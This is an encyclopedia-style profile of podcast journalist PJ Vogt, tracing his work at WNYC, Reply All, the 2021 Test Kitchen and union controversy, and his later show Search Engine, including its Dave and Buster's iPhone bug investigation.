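# PJ Vogt: from Reply All to the Search Engine podcast

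## Public radio and the making of Reply All

PJ Vogt is an American podcast journalist who hosts Search Engine, a show for general listeners that takes up one question per episode. He and Alex Goldman earlier created Reply All, a podcast about the internet, which Vogt left in 2021 after former colleagues criticised his conduct at work. Search Engine regularly covers artificial intelligence, so people who follow the public argument about AI may well come across his work there. They may also know him through Hard Fork, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton's technology podcast. In Dot Social's *Building the internet you want to find, with Search Engine's PJ Vogt*, he talks about the Forkiverse, a social network that Search Engine and Hard Fork launched together for their audiences.

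### WNYC and TLDR

Vogt came to podcasting from WNYC, New York's public radio station. By June 2012 WNYC credited him as a producer of On the Media, a programme about the press, and he was already working with Goldman. The two interviewed the game developer Tim Schafer, who had raised $3.3 million from fans on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for a game he had not yet designed. In May 2014 WNYC listed Vogt as an associate producer. This American Life and NPR's All Things Considered also aired some of his work, according to a speaker biography from The Wheeler Centre, a literary organisation in Melbourne.

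In Podster Magazine's *Interview with Alex Goldman* (2016), Goldman said he worked as a network administrator from 2005 to 2010 and disliked it, then quit for an unpaid internship at WNYC and worked weekends as a mover.

Vogt and Goldman's first show together, TLDR, began as an entry in a WNYC contest in which staff could pitch programmes. The station made pilots of the ideas it liked, and Anna Sale's Death, Sex & Money was one of the winners. Vogt and Goldman reached the final and lost, but their executive producer asked whether they could make the show anyway with what the station already had. TLDR became a short podcast about technology and culture from On the Media, with an accompanying blog.

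The episodes listed on WNYC's staff page *PJ Vogt* are already much like Reply All. One was about an experiment in which the dating site OkCupid told badly matched users that they were well matched. Another was about whether the rapper Childish Gambino took his name from an online Wu-Tang name generator, a trivial question that led to a long search. Episode 38 of TLDR, from October 2014, was about a young writer for a video game website who had become an adviser to thousands of lonely teenage boys, including Vogt. He and Goldman also won an award from the Third Coast audio festival for what the festival's page *PJ Vogt* calls a profile of "America's preeminent poop songwriter".

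Late in 2014, Vogt and Goldman left for Gimlet Media, a for-profit podcast company that Alex Blumberg, a former producer at This American Life and Planet Money, had founded that year with Matthew Lieber. Gimlet's first show was StartUp, in which Blumberg told the story of starting the company. Vogt and Goldman were its fourth and fifth employees. Goldman told Podster Magazine that they moved because Blumberg would edit them and because they could do things that public radio would not allow. His example was an episode about LSD, which they had suggested at WNYC without success. Gimlet released it in November 2015, and The Atlantic named it one of the 50 best podcast episodes of the year.

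Choosing a name took months. Vogt wanted "Handshake" or "Never Better", and Goldman pushed for "The Known World". Blumberg finally shut them in a room until they had one. The hosts agree that Goldman's wife thought of "Reply All", but they disagree about who brought it up at the decisive moment. Vogt says in Third Coast Festival's *BEHIND THE SCENES with PJ Vogt* that it was Goldman, while Goldman says Vogt suggested it after the group had left it off its shortlist.

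### How Reply All worked

The show opened on 24 November 2014 with two episodes. In one, a woman uses an app by the artist Miranda July to have a stranger tell her ex that she loves him. Other early episodes were about people who had shaped the internet, such as Ethan Zuckerman, who created the pop-up ad and had to deal with the consequences. Others covered places the internet had changed, such as Colgate University, where racist posts spread on the app Yik Yak.

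Reply All's stories grew in length and scope. In 2016 the reporter Sruthi Pinnamaneni made a four-part series about a man who blogged from prison. The next year Goldman took a call from a fake technical-support line, kept ringing the scammers back, and eventually flew to India to meet the man who ran the call centre. The first twenty episodes had run about 15 to 22 minutes, but by 2020 episodes ran from 45 minutes to two hours.

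The show ran lighter recurring segments between investigations. In "Yes Yes No", which started in January 2015, Blumberg, the head of the company, played the person baffled by an obscure post, and Vogt and Goldman explained it to him. The segment began with internet trivia, but by December 2016 the hosts were using it to explain political conspiracy theories, first Pizzagate and then, in June 2018, QAnon. In "Sports, Sports, Sports", Blumberg explained sports tweets to the hosts. "Super Tech Support", which started in July 2015, took on strange technical problems from listeners and friends, and drew on Goldman's years as a network administrator. The show also held call-ins and invented a holiday, Email Debt Forgiveness Day, on which anyone could answer an old email however late.

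Vogt had thought about how to explain the internet to people who knew very different amounts about it. He told Third Coast Festival that the office was a useful test because one colleague wrote code and another proudly owned a phone with no internet, so each would object to a different assumption. He also filled in the background quickly, in the voice of a television recap, so that people who already knew it did not get bored.

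The hosts kept their reported stories secret from each other until they recorded. One would then tell the story to the other on tape, so the questions listeners hear come from someone who does not know the ending. In The A.V. Club's *The hosts of Reply All never want to stop falling* (2020), Goldman said that the reactions were real but that the arrangement was a nuisance because one of them would have to leave a story meeting halfway through. Goldman kept the India story secret from Vogt for two or three months by his own estimate, or four or five by Vogt's, while Vogt covered for him with other stories.

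The Reply All team started each episode from the tape, an approach Vogt described as standard for radio producers in Big Think's *The Art of the Podcast, with Reply All's P.J. Vogt*. He explained that producers may keep three funny moments and one good anecdote from a two-hour interview, put them in order, and write only what will carry the listener from one to the next. A show made this way can't use a surprise that nobody recorded.

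Blumberg edited the programme for its first six or eight months. Tim Howard, who joined as senior producer and became executive producer, later did most of the editing. By 2020 Pinnamaneni and Vogt were also editing, so Vogt had a say in his colleagues' stories as well as his own. Goldman described Howard as the person who would not let them stop. When the hosts thought they had enough voices, he sent them back to interview for another hour or talk to another person.

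Editing changed one of Vogt's early stories, a December 2014 report on fans of the boy band One Direction who believed that two of its members were secretly a couple and that a film producer named Keith Calder was part of the cover-up. TLDR had once mentioned Calder in passing and called the matter too complicated to go into. Vogt's first draft was mostly an interview with Calder, and it ended on the thought that the internet had made him a kind of uncle to a world of teenagers. Blumberg politely told Vogt that he had overwritten the ending and exaggerated how close Calder was to the fans. Their talks had also raised the question of why this conspiracy theory was charming when most are ugly. Vogt needed to speak to believers to answer it, and the draft had none, so he found some.

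He opened those interviews by saying he did not believe the theory, then asked for the best case for it. He compared his job to the straight man's in a comedy scene, who has to point out what is odd but is secretly on the odd character's side. The approach is practical as well as courteous, because people who know where the interviewer stands can spend the time explaining themselves rather than guessing how he will present them. It relies on the interviewer to supply the doubt, and it suits a harmless theory about a boy band better than it would a dangerous one.

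The staff tried to turn down pitches in which something unusual occurs but means nothing, which they called "This Thing Happened". Goldman wanted a story to take two or three more unexpected turns after the first. Vogt thought even the stories they accepted came out flawed. "Every radio story is broken," he told the interview podcast Longform in 2017.

### "The Case of the Missing Hit"

Vogt's best-known investigation came out on 5 March 2020. It concerned a tune that Tyler Gillett, a filmmaker in California, had sung to his wife after a holiday party and that she had never heard. He was certain it had been a hit in the 1990s, something between U2 and the Barenaked Ladies. According to Vice's *The New 'Reply All' Episode About a Lost 90s Song*, he remembered a flute introduction, a guitar solo and a line about a ringside ticket to a Holyfield fight, but he found nothing on Google. He recorded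 the song himself, singing the instrumental parts, hoping an app would recognise it. A friend of Vogt's forwarded Gillett's email as a courtesy, convinced there was no story in it.

Vogt told The New York Times in *A Song No One Remembered. A Podcast That's Hard to Forget* (2020) that either the song existed or Gillett had made it up. Neither answer was comfortable, because it meant either that a song with radio play was missing from a record that is supposed to hold everything, or that a man had composed an entire pop song and mistaken it for a memory.

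According to Polly's *Reply All "The Case Of The Missing Hit"*, someone in Trinidad and Tobago had posted the guitar riff and a few of the words online, which gave Gillett a little supporting evidence. Vogt then hired a band and took it into a Los Angeles studio, where Gillett directed the musicians from memory. Vogt now had a full recording to play to people who had known the music of the period through their work.

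Critics at Rolling Stone did not recognise the song. Neither did Rob Sheffield, a veteran critic, although he judged from the sound and lyrics that it dated from 1997 to 1999. Steven Page, the former singer of the Barenaked Ladies, said it was not one of theirs. His description of how the record business worked in those years led Vogt to hypothesise that a large label might have signed an artist, got the song onto the radio and then shelved the record. That would explain why Gillett knew the song and nobody else did. The band's producer suggested instead that Gillett had unconsciously assembled it from pieces of other songs.

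Evan Olson, a songwriter in Greensboro, North Carolina, replied to a Facebook post of the lyrics that he had written the song, which was called "So Much Better". Universal had signed Olson because of a home demo. It delayed the album of his recordings, released it in 1999 with little promotion, and eventually dropped him. The hypothesis Vogt had taken from Page was close to right.

The song was still on Spotify, although the episode's blurb, which the user dnash (2020), in *Reply All*, posted on the discussion site MetaFilter, described it as "completely scrubbed from the internet". Vogt told Vulture's *P.J. Vogt on Reply All's Instantly Legendary Episode* that he found it there before the episode came out. He was annoyed because he had been guessing at titles with "better" in them and had missed it. Vice also suggested that a Reddit forum for half-remembered things might have identified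 the song without the show's efforts. Vogt largely agreed, saying there were probably smarter and less enjoyable plans than recording the song again. He called the show "the SWAT team you call in when you've lost a penny", and said the search was partly a way to slip in a short documentary about alternative rock in the period just before file sharing hit the music business.

Vogt led the reporting and told the story, although "Super Tech Support" was usually Goldman's territory. The blurb credits Vogt with this case, and The A.V. Club's *Reply All's search for an ungoogleable song* likewise describes him hiring the band, taking the recording around and finding Olson. Vogt credited Emmanuel Dzotsi, Phia Bennin and Damiano Marchetti with production work, and Howard with shaping the narrative and designing the sound. The team worked fast. Vogt later spoke loosely of "months of work", but when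 he checked his inbox for Vulture, he found that the first conversation with Gillett dated from 16 February, eighteen days before release.

### Audience, sale and a third host

Reply All found listeners almost at once, reaching number five on the US iTunes podcast chart in December 2014. It won the technology category of the Academy of Podcasters awards in 2015. Quartz named the first part of Goldman's India story the best technology episode of 2017, and The New Yorker ranked the show sixth among the podcasts of 2019. By its fourth anniversary, in November 2018, the show had passed 100 million downloads over 131 episodes, according to Song Exploder's *Bonus Episode* (2018). That is an average of more than 750,000 per episode, though downloads don't measure how many people listened.

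"The Case of the Missing Hit", which The Guardian called "perhaps the best-ever episode of any podcast", pushed the audience higher. Within two weeks, the show's overall audience had risen 35 percent, a Spotify spokeswoman told The New York Times. Spotify owned the show by then and did not publish numbers for single episodes.

Spotify announced on 6 February 2019 that it was buying Gimlet, along with Anchor, a company that made podcasting tools. It did not disclose the terms (Reisinger, 2019, *Spotify Makes Major Podcast Push With Gimlet Media and Anchor Acquisitions*). The price usually given for Gimlet is about $230 million. Nieman Lab's *Anchor too?* (2019) reported that figure but warned that the final number might differ. If the figure is right, Spotify paid more than three times what Gimlet was thought to be worth in mid-2017 (Gwynn, 2019, *Spotify acquires podcast companies Gimlet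 and Anchor*), and far more than buyers had paid in earlier deals of the kind. AdExchanger's *Spotify Buys Anchor And Gimlet In Major Foray Into Podcasting* compared the price with the $55 million that iHeartMedia had paid for Stuff Media a few months before.

Vogt saw a resemblance between podcasting and the story of his missing song. He told Vulture that while working on the episode, the team had joked nervously about profiling a culture industry just after a lot of money had poured into it. He did not expect podcasting to collapse, but he thought companies were releasing many shows to see which would succeed, much as record labels had once done with bands, and that listeners had limited time.

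Reply All added Dzotsi as its third host in October 2020. His three-part series on infighting among Alabama Democrats had run on the show in December 2019. Vogt told The A.V. Club that much of his excitement about the show now came from its younger producers, who had their own ideas about which stories to tell.

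## The Test Kitchen and Vogt's departure in 2021

In early 2021 Reply All began releasing The Test Kitchen, a planned four-part series on racism at Condé Nast's food magazine Bon Appétit. Sruthi Pinnamaneni, Reply All's senior reporter, hosted the series rather than any of the show's three hosts. Vogt worked on it as a producer and editor, according to Eric Eddings, a former Gimlet host. Eddings's criticism led to the series' cancellation after two episodes. Within two weeks of the second episode, Vogt and Pinnamaneni had both left Reply All.

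### What the series reported

Bon Appétit's troubles had become public the summer before. Leszkiewicz (2021) recounted in *Reply All's "The Test Kitchen" investigates a scandal at a US food magazine* that its editor-in-chief, Adam Rapoport, published a note supporting the Black Lives Matter protests in late May 2020. He resigned in June, after an old photograph of him in a racist costume surfaced. Business Insider then reported complaints from employees of colour that white colleagues got better professional opportunities.

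Pinnamaneni spent eight months on the story, which starts in 2010, when Rapoport took over the magazine. The first episode, "Original Sin", came out on 4 February 2021. According to Vulture's *What Went Wrong at Gimlet?*, the sin was that the people with power at the magazine were of one kind, typically white and with the same class background and tastes. The current and former employees she interviewed were all people of colour. Some were temps and junior staff who had felt like second-class citizens, and others were more senior and felt complicit in the culture.

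Pinnamaneni turned to her own workplace at the end of the second episode, on 12 February. She told listeners that "Gimlet had its own version of these problems" and that she had not supported its union drive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a 'disingenuous' email sparked a scandal at 'Reply All'*. She said she had talked about the drive only to complain that it was "stepping on my toes", and that her work on Bon Appétit had shown her how wrong she was. She added that employees should not have to make such choices, because the people in charge held the real power. The newsletter Friday Things disputed that this counted as an acknowledgement, because the mention was brief and came late in the episode.

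### The union drive

About ten Gimlet staff members and contractors, at least half of them people of colour, had started organising in late summer 2018. The group included Eddings, who hosted the Gimlet podcast The Nod with Brittany Luse. They wanted the company to recruit, keep and promote more workers of colour and to improve working conditions. Vulture reported that the two aims overlapped because many of Gimlet's Black and brown workers were on contracts that typically came without benefits and offered less job security.

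The organisers approached the teams one by one and left Reply All until last. Eddings explained that Vogt and Goldman had some of the closest ties to management, that many organisers did not know them, and that those who did were uneasy about vouching for them. The Reply All team resented being last and resisted the organisers more strongly than anyone else in the company. A source familiar with the team's thinking told Vulture that the team was mainly worried about how the committee would decide who belonged in the union, and how that would affect the running of the show.

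Those doubts mattered because of the show's position at Gimlet. Reply All brought in most of the company's advertising audience, and most of its senior members had been there since the earliest days. Former staff said the team got priority for scarce studio time and could go straight to Alex Blumberg, Gimlet's co-founder, while everyone else went through normal channels. The organisers were seeking voluntary recognition, in which an employer accepts a union without a staff vote, so they had to persuade management. The people management listened to most were against them or unsure.

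Most of the staff did not know that the company was also negotiating its sale to Spotify. The committee learned of the talks in January 2019 and agreed to Blumberg's request to delay the union drive in case it put the deal at risk. Gimlet recognised the union two months after the sale. Vogt and Goldman held considerable shares and reportedly did well from the deal, although Vulture did not connect this with their view of the union.

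### Eddings's thread

On 6 February 2021, between the first and second episodes, Pinnamaneni emailed Eddings to say she would be talking about Gimlet in the series, and offered to tell him by phone what she planned to say. Eddings did not answer. He told the Los Angeles Times that the approach felt "really disingenuous", because she had had about two years to get in touch and, in his view, owed him an apology. Then he listened to the series and recognised his own experience in it. He also doubted that the Bon Appétit employees had known what happened at Gimlet when they agreed to talk.

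He posted his thread on Twitter on 16 February. He wrote that Vogt and Pinnamaneni had "contributed to a near identical toxic dynamic at Gimlet" and had aggressively opposed several efforts to diversify its staff and programmes. Singal (2021) reproduced the text in *The Reply All Implosion Shows What A Toxic, Circular-Firing-Squad Mess Media Is*.

Eddings's allegations against Vogt included indifference. He wrote that he had asked Vogt several times to join the company's diversity group or speak up at staff meetings. He said Vogt answered that he liked the show's reputation as a clique. Vogt told Eddings that he cared about diversity but needed time to work out what he could do outside his own team.

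The allegations about the union drive were more serious. Eddings wrote that the Reply All team, led by Vogt, Pinnamaneni and Goldman, had used its weight "as a cudgel" against voluntary recognition. He said he had seen "harassing messages" from Vogt to other organisers and had heard him denigrate colleagues. He also described begging Vogt, in a meeting, not to attack the union. Vogt was messaging Pinnamaneni on Slack at the time, and told Eddings that she had called him "a piece of shit" and that she wanted him to know. When Eddings objected, Vogt said he would stop messaging her.

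Eddings then told Vogt about colleagues of colour who felt they had faced discrimination, and about a senior leader who had avoided working with Eddings on diversity because he seemed too angry. Eddings said that Vogt ignored the point about diversity and told him he had in fact seemed angry.

Eddings also wrote that neither of them had been obliged to support him or the union. When he met Vogt in the autumn of 2020, Vogt's first words were "You were right about the union". Vogt sent the union an apology the week before the thread. Tubefilter's *Hosts Of Gimlet Media's 'Reply All' Step Down After Allegations Of Toxic* (2021) reported that Vogt had also apologised to Eddings personally, but Eddings mentioned only the remark about the union. Eddings had heard that Goldman, by then on the union's bargaining committee, had become a staunch ally.

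Former colleagues soon backed him. Luse wrote that some people working on the series had been "silent or complicit" while colleagues of colour and union supporters struggled beside them. Starlee Kine, who made Gimlet's Mystery Show, said she had long been calling the company toxic. Gabe Lozada wrote about the trauma he had seen and experienced there, as Goforth reported in *After podcast about Bon Appetit's toxic culture, Reply All host takes leave*. The Gimlet union also tweeted its support.

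### What Vogt admitted

Vogt and Pinnamaneni apologised on Twitter on the evening of 17 February. Vogt wrote that he had "deeply failed as an ally" during the union drive and had been "a baby and a jerk about it". He regretted not considering what it meant to be at odds with a movement led largely by young producers of colour. He denied having meant to stop the union and said he was very glad it had succeeded, according to Gizmodo Australia. Pinnamaneni called her conduct "ill-informed, ignorant, and hurtful" and said she should have used her power to support colleagues who had less.

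Vogt accepted that he had been on the wrong side of the dispute and behaved badly in it. In the passages the press quoted, he did not address the alleged harassing messages or the exchange about Pinnamaneni's insult.

Vulture interviewed ten former Gimlet staff members over the following weeks and found wide agreement about Reply All's privileged position and its resistance to the union, but nobody would describe what was in the messages. Eddings had also accused Pinnamaneni of holding an anti-union meeting, but a former staff member and someone still at the company said it was a chance to raise concerns without the organisers present. Eddings is the only source for the conversation in which Vogt passed on the insult, and Vogt and Pinnamaneni declined to comment.

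Singal, a journalist who objected to the coverage, argued that other reporters had treated ambiguous allegations as fact. He thought the apologies proved little, because neither of the accused could have kept working with their colleagues without expressing remorse. He also noted that someone could favour diversity and still dislike particular union demands, such as a company-wide policy on choosing guests, but conceded that he did not know whether this was Vogt's reason.

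Vulture's investigation, published after Singal's article, answered two of the questions he had raised. The Reply All team's reported objections were about the union's membership and the running of the show. The team was also not alone, since Gimlet's longest-serving employees were generally the most sceptical. These findings make hostility to diversity a less certain explanation for the resistance, but they don't settle how Vogt treated the organisers, which was a large part of Eddings's complaint.

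### How he left

Vogt wrote in his apology that he had asked the team's permission to step away. The same evening, Lydia Polgreen, Gimlet's managing director, emailed the staff. Gizmodo Australia took her email to mean that Vogt was taking a leave of absence from Reply All, while Tubefilter took it to mean that he was leaving the show entirely. Vulture reported that the departure was permanent, according to The A.V. Club's *Reply All's P.J. Vogt departs series amid The Test Kitchen pushback*.

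On 25 February, Goldman announced that both of them had decided to leave the Reply All team. The Independent's *'Reply All' podcast paused amid charges of toxic behavior* (2021) reported, however, that Spotify said they still worked at Gimlet. In March, Vulture described both as on leave from Gimlet, so "leave" was accurate about Vogt's employment but not about his place on the show.

The change was greater for Vogt than for Pinnamaneni. Polgreen explained in her email that The Test Kitchen was already going to be Pinnamaneni's last story for Reply All before she moved to other Gimlet projects, so she left partway through the series instead of at the end. Vogt had not planned to leave, and he was giving up a show he had helped create.

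### Why the series ended

In a two-minute message on the show's feed, Goldman cancelled the two remaining episodes and paused Reply All. He said the team should never have published the series as reported and called doing so "a systemic editorial failure". He said the former colleagues' accounts had led the team to ask whether it could keep airing the story without examining itself and what had happened at Gimlet.

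Few critics questioned the facts about Bon Appétit. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The ongoing fight against racism in newsrooms* (2021) noted that the series had won wide praise for its detail and nuance, and attributed the failure to hypocrisy. Today in Tabs' *Notes Appétit* expressed more doubt about the reception, based on a "kind of scoldy" Reddit post Vogt had addressed to listeners shortly before the thread appeared.

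Hypocrisy alone would not make the reporting inaccurate. Eddings's point about the sources is harder to answer. Pinnamaneni had asked people to relive painful experiences at work, and they might have refused if they had known how people of colour described her own workplace. Her disclosure in the second episode came too late to help them choose.

Cancelling the series meant that some Bon Appétit employees' stories would go unheard, and Goldman apologised to them. The third episode was going to cover the magazine's video team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular podcast 'Reply All' discontinues controversial miniseries 'The Test Kitchen'*. Eddings had written that the employees deserved to have their stories told. The team argued over whether to take down the first two episodes and decided to leave them online with an apology attached, with Goldman saying, "We don't want to bury our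 failure."

### Afterwards

Vogt's statement of 17 February appears to remain his main public account of the dispute. When he returned with Search Engine in 2023, Vulture's *Search Engine Is the Spiritual Successor to Reply All* noted that he might have been expected to make a show about "cancel culture" but had not. The publicity for his later interviews focuses on his work. Channels with Peter Kafka's *Podcast Pioneer PJ Vogt's Second Act* (2025) is billed as a conversation about what he gave up and gained by running a smaller show with more control. He and Pinnamaneni, who work together again, discuss starting over in Audible's *PJ Vogt and Sruthi Pinnamaneni on Search Engine*.

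Goldman has been more open about the aftermath. In *Alex Goldman has entered his basement tapes era*, he told Harrigan that some people were angry with him for supposedly covering for Vogt, and others for being a bad friend to him. He also said he had never had a journalism job without Vogt, whom he called an "incredible writer and editor", and that starting a new show alone terrified him.

Reply All released an episode about its mistakes, "The Test Kitchen Revisited", on 29 April 2021, and resumed in June with Goldman and Dzotsi as hosts. Rowles (2021), in *'Reply All' Is Back*, found the first new episode "unremarkable". New episodes were sporadic for the rest of the year, and Quah, in *This Era of Reply All Has Ended*, thought they often felt a little off. The show took another break in January 2022 and returned in March.

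In May the two hosts announced that they were leaving. In *A Message About the Future of the Show*, the Reply All team did not attribute the decision to any one person and said that staff who had worked there for five, six or seven years were ready for other things. Goldman and Dzotsi's last episode came out on 23 June 2022. Spotify did not formally cancel Reply All, and Vogt later introduced Search Engine in an episode on the show's feed.

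## How Search Engine began and how it is made

Vogt started his own podcast feed on 14 March 2022 with Crypto Island, a limited series on cryptocurrency and his first independent reporting since leaving Gimlet. Goldman and Dzotsi released their last Reply All episode three months later, in June. Search Engine later took over Vogt's feed, so sources give both 2022 and 2023 as the year the show began.

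### One feed, two shows

Crypto Island started from a video of a tropical island supposedly full of people who had got rich on Bitcoin and Dogecoin. Vogt also reported on a group that tried to buy a copy of the US Constitution at auction, and asked a 19-year-old from Spain why he had wanted to own it. He profiled a baker who had become a crypto sceptic and spent three days at a Bitcoin conference in Miami. When a risky financial product set off a crash that May, he quickly released an episode about its founder. The eighth episode appeared on 28 June. He travelled to Greenland for the ninth and last, "The End", which did not come out until 22 December. Vulture called the series "thoroughly excellent" and described it as looser and more experimental than what followed.

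My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Search Engine* dates the show's trailer to 13 January 2023 and its first episode, about how sad zoo monkeys are, to 12 May. Regular publication began on 7 July with an episode in which Antoni Porowski of the television show Queer Eye asked whether airplane coffee was safe to drink. Search Engine's website dates the launch to the summer of 2023, which is the better date for the show. The earlier date is that of the feed, though the team sometimes treats the two as one. For example, its notes to a January 2026 episode on Venezuela link to "The End" as "our 2022 episode on Greenland".

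The feed made no money at first. Vogt was paying for reporting trips, fact-checkers and sound designers, and did not want to run advertisements, so he set up a page where listeners could choose to pay. A few hundred did. He decided that they were now his boss and should have a corporate board meeting, so he and Pinnamaneni put on suits and presented the finances over Zoom in front of a picture of a giant fake spreadsheet. The meeting became an annual event for paying subscribers. In December 2025 the team released that year's meeting to everyone as Search Engine's *Unlocked* (2025), and much of what outsiders know about how the show works comes from it.

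### From a question to an episode

The trailer asked listeners to email their questions, and many episodes start with one. Others start with a question from someone Vogt knows or a well-known guest. The actor Maya Hawke wanted to know why Netflix wouldn't tell her how many people watched Stranger Things, and a four-year-old asked why we don't eat people. Vogt also asks his own questions, including whether anyone actually likes their job, which he had been saving for the singer Craig Finn since he was 25.

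The team chooses among them together. Vogt told Dot Social that the show looks like his brain but is really "a hive mind", with different people on the team curious about different things at any moment. Listeners' emails also influence the choice, although he admitted that asking the audience for input can be "kind of a dodge", because the host still controls the inbox. Pinnamaneni spent several months trying to interest Vogt in data centres after a friend, an acoustical engineer who used to work on concert halls, told her that data centres now took up all his time. Vogt couldn't get curious about the subject, so she reported the story herself, and it became the two-part series Colossus.

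Pinnamaneni chooses questions by fairly specific criteria, which she took from Reply All's "Yes Yes No" segments, many of which she had produced. In her view, a good question has layers, so the answer can move from one world into another. It should have characters if possible, and old recordings or funny material from the internet, so that the episode is more than people talking in a room.

The quickest way to make an episode is to find one person who already knows the answer and explains it well. Vogt asked Kelefa Sanneh, a New Yorker writer who has written a history of popular music, about finding new music in middle age. Sanneh returned in April 2025, this time to investigate why Russian rappers had taken over the Spotify page of the American band Cake. A mistake in Spotify's system caused it, according to the *Search Engine* episode list.

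For some questions, Vogt interviews someone with first-hand experience as well as an expert. When he asked why drug dealers put fentanyl in everything, since killing customers seems bad for business, he first interviewed Ben Westhoff, a reporter who had made recordings in a Chinese fentanyl lab. In a second episode, he interviewed Luis, a former dealer and user, who could explain the decision from the dealer's side.

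Conversations like these also leave time for slower work. Colossus took about a year, including four or five months of concentrated effort, while Pinnamaneni was editing every other episode. A late trip to Memphis added a section and delayed the series, and Vogt filled the gap with an interview he could finish in days.

The opening question usually leads to a bigger one. Vulture's example was an episode on why cities can't turn empty offices into apartments, which moved from urban development to zoning, the politics of new housing, and then generational turnover. The team can also start with a piece of tape and find the larger subject later. While interviewing an expert for an episode on who buys luggage at airport luggage shops, Vogt discovered that the expert had bought luggage at one. Pinnamaneni laughed every time she heard the tape, but the team had no episode to put it in, and it went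 unused for a long time. The team eventually put together a history of airport commerce so that it could use the tape.

The show does not answer every question it takes up. An episode on how to know when to stop drinking came with a warning that a podcast had no business trying to answer that, and instead offered the writer A.J. Daulerio's account of his own recovery. An early episode on Elon Musk's behaviour set out three theories. The team sets a question aside when it is missing part of the story. It has a good interview with a historian of Ticketmaster but nothing yet to make the episode more than a company history, and it still hopes to explain why nobody throws rubbish into volcanoes. It rarely gives up on a story completely, but it did abandon one about an arson case in a listener's town because people close to the events did not want it on the air.

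### "The Dave and Busters Anomaly"

The method is easiest to follow in Search Engine's *The Dave and Buster's Anomaly*, released on 9 May 2025. In February, a listener named Eric had told Vogt that if someone recorded an audio message on an iPhone and mentioned Dave and Buster's, an American chain of restaurants with arcades, another iPhone would never receive it. Vogt tested this during the call. His message about a rival chain, Chuck E. Cheese, arrived, but when he sent one about Dave and Buster's, Eric saw only three dots.

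Vogt traced the discovery to Nicole Williams, who had posted about it on Facebook in January. Her best friend had spent about a month sending her messages about a discount pass at the restaurant and getting no reply. Williams had already run tests and found that the messages reached her husband's Android phone and that the word "busters" went through on its own.

Her Facebook friends suspected a feud between the two companies, and others suspected censorship. Vogt doubted both. He found one earlier report on Apple's forum, which moderators had closed without a reply, and none in a 22,000-member Reddit community for Dave and Buster's fans. He then visited a branch in Brooklyn because he thought the staff must have noticed the bug. They hadn't, because they told people they were "at work" rather than naming the chain. The manager asked him to leave. He found no evidence about the bug there,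 but he did meet a couple who used the dancing game for exercise.

Andy Grieve, a film editor at the office, made the breakthrough when he found that the message would send if he said the name very slowly. He knew that his editing software sometimes rejected file names with special characters, and the chain officially spells its name with an ampersand. But typing "Dave & Buster's" in a text message caused no trouble, so the ampersand alone could not explain the failure.

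Vogt took the problem to Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Stamos pointed out that iPhones had used AI to transcribe audio messages since late 2023. When someone says the restaurant's name at normal speed, the iPhone transcribes it with the ampersand. That character has a special meaning in computer code, so a program has to mark, or "escape", any ampersand meant as ordinary text. Stamos suspected that the iPhone was failing to do this. One of Apple's security systems, designed to keep hackers from using a message to take over a phone, would then treat the ampersand as a possible attack and block the message.

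He ran the test on a clean iPhone connected to his computer and watched the phone's logs. They showed errors in the part of the system that prepares audio messages, but none identified the exact step. Other iPhone specialists confirmed that the ampersand was responsible and that the fault was on the sender's side. Apple told the show it was a rare bug with no security risk and promised a fix.

The programmer Guilherme Rambo supplied the missing step about four weeks later. *Cracking The Dave & Buster's Anomaly* (Willison, 2025) reports that Rambo's logs from an affected device contained an error in reading XHTML, a strict form of the markup used for web pages. An unescaped ampersand makes XHTML invalid. According to TidBITS's *Guilherme Rambo Explains the Dave & Buster's Messages Anomaly* (2025), Apple's BlastDoor security system correctly refused the message. Stamos's theory was therefore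 correct in outline. The Search Engine team was wrong to think that only one phrase would cause the failure, since a software tester at Workroom Productions got the same result with "M&S", the British retailer.

Stamos had told Vogt that people were building AI systems beyond human comprehension and then building their lives around them, and Vogt ended the episode by adding this to his own list of anxieties about AI. The bug is a poor example of that worry, because the AI spelled the restaurant's name correctly in its transcription, and the failure came from ordinary code that handled the text afterwards. TidBITS called the error, forgetting to escape an ampersand, "a classic mistake".

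### The team and its tools

Vogt and Pinnamaneni created Search Engine, and Pinnamaneni edits it. Vogt said that nobody wants to come back from reporting knowing less than she wants to know. Garrott Graham is the senior producer and sometimes reports. Armen Bazarian writes the music. Emily Maltaire joined as an associate producer in 2025, and freelancers help with some episodes.

She said the original idea was to do some of what Reply All did, but much more easily, with an explainer built on a question, archive recordings and perhaps one interview. The Reply All team had tried to keep the funny, unplanned parts of a conversation while fitting them into the best possible structure, and Vogt said the only way to do that was to work very long hours. Producers and editors did most of that work. Search Engine has no co-host and uses that style only occasionally, which Vogt says is largely deliberate.

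When a subscriber at the board meeting asked how the team used AI, Vogt said it did so carefully and gave two examples, neither of which involved AI writing the script. Descript, an audio program, transcribes interviews automatically, which saves producers from typing out three or four hours of tape. It also lets them cut the recording by editing the text, which Vogt prefers to the older way of working. In his second example, he asks AI for a first overview of a subject, much as he would use Wikipedia, and then goes to the primary sources because AI can "deeply hallucinate". He worried that people who used these tools badly could lose critical thinking skills they need.

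### Critical reception

Vulture's 2023 review praised the show's sense of discovery and said that its critic had missed hearing Vogt's narrative voice. It also said the episodes had so much of that voice that they could feel "a little overwritten". Alex Blumberg had told Vogt much the same about his One Direction story nine years earlier. Vulture, Time, The Economist and Vogue named Search Engine one of the best podcasts of 2023. The show's description, as reproduced on Podstatus' *Search Engine* page, still advertises this, adding "OK, in 2023, but still..."

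Some of the praise comes from colleagues. An older version of Search Engine's About page quotes Ezra Klein, who had been a guest, calling the show "explanatory journalism at its best". It also quotes a Vulture list of picks by podcast makers, one of whom thought the show reached the heights of Reply All "while being an entirely different show".

Vulture was most interested in Search Engine's weekly schedule. Reported podcasts were struggling in 2023 because they cost more than chat shows and came out less often, which gave them fewer chances to become a habit for listeners. Search Engine kept to its schedule by mixing elaborate investigations with polished interviews. Vulture thought such a show could, in theory, last for decades.

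### Money and audience

The weekly pace ended in 2025, when the team was short of staff and agreed with the company that sold its advertising to deliver fewer episodes. Average downloads per episode, counted over roughly two months after release, still rose from about 250,000 in 2024 to nearly 280,000 in 2025. Total downloads also grew modestly. The show's website lists them at well over a million a month.

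The most popular episode of 2025 was an interview about how to use a phone less, and the second was an interview with the internet writer Ryan Broderick about Dubai chocolate. Three reported stories came next: the Dave and Buster's investigation, one on microplastics and one on yogurt. Interviews are cheaper to make than reported stories, but they can evidently draw at least as many listeners. Vogt said he was glad to see both kinds of episode on the list.

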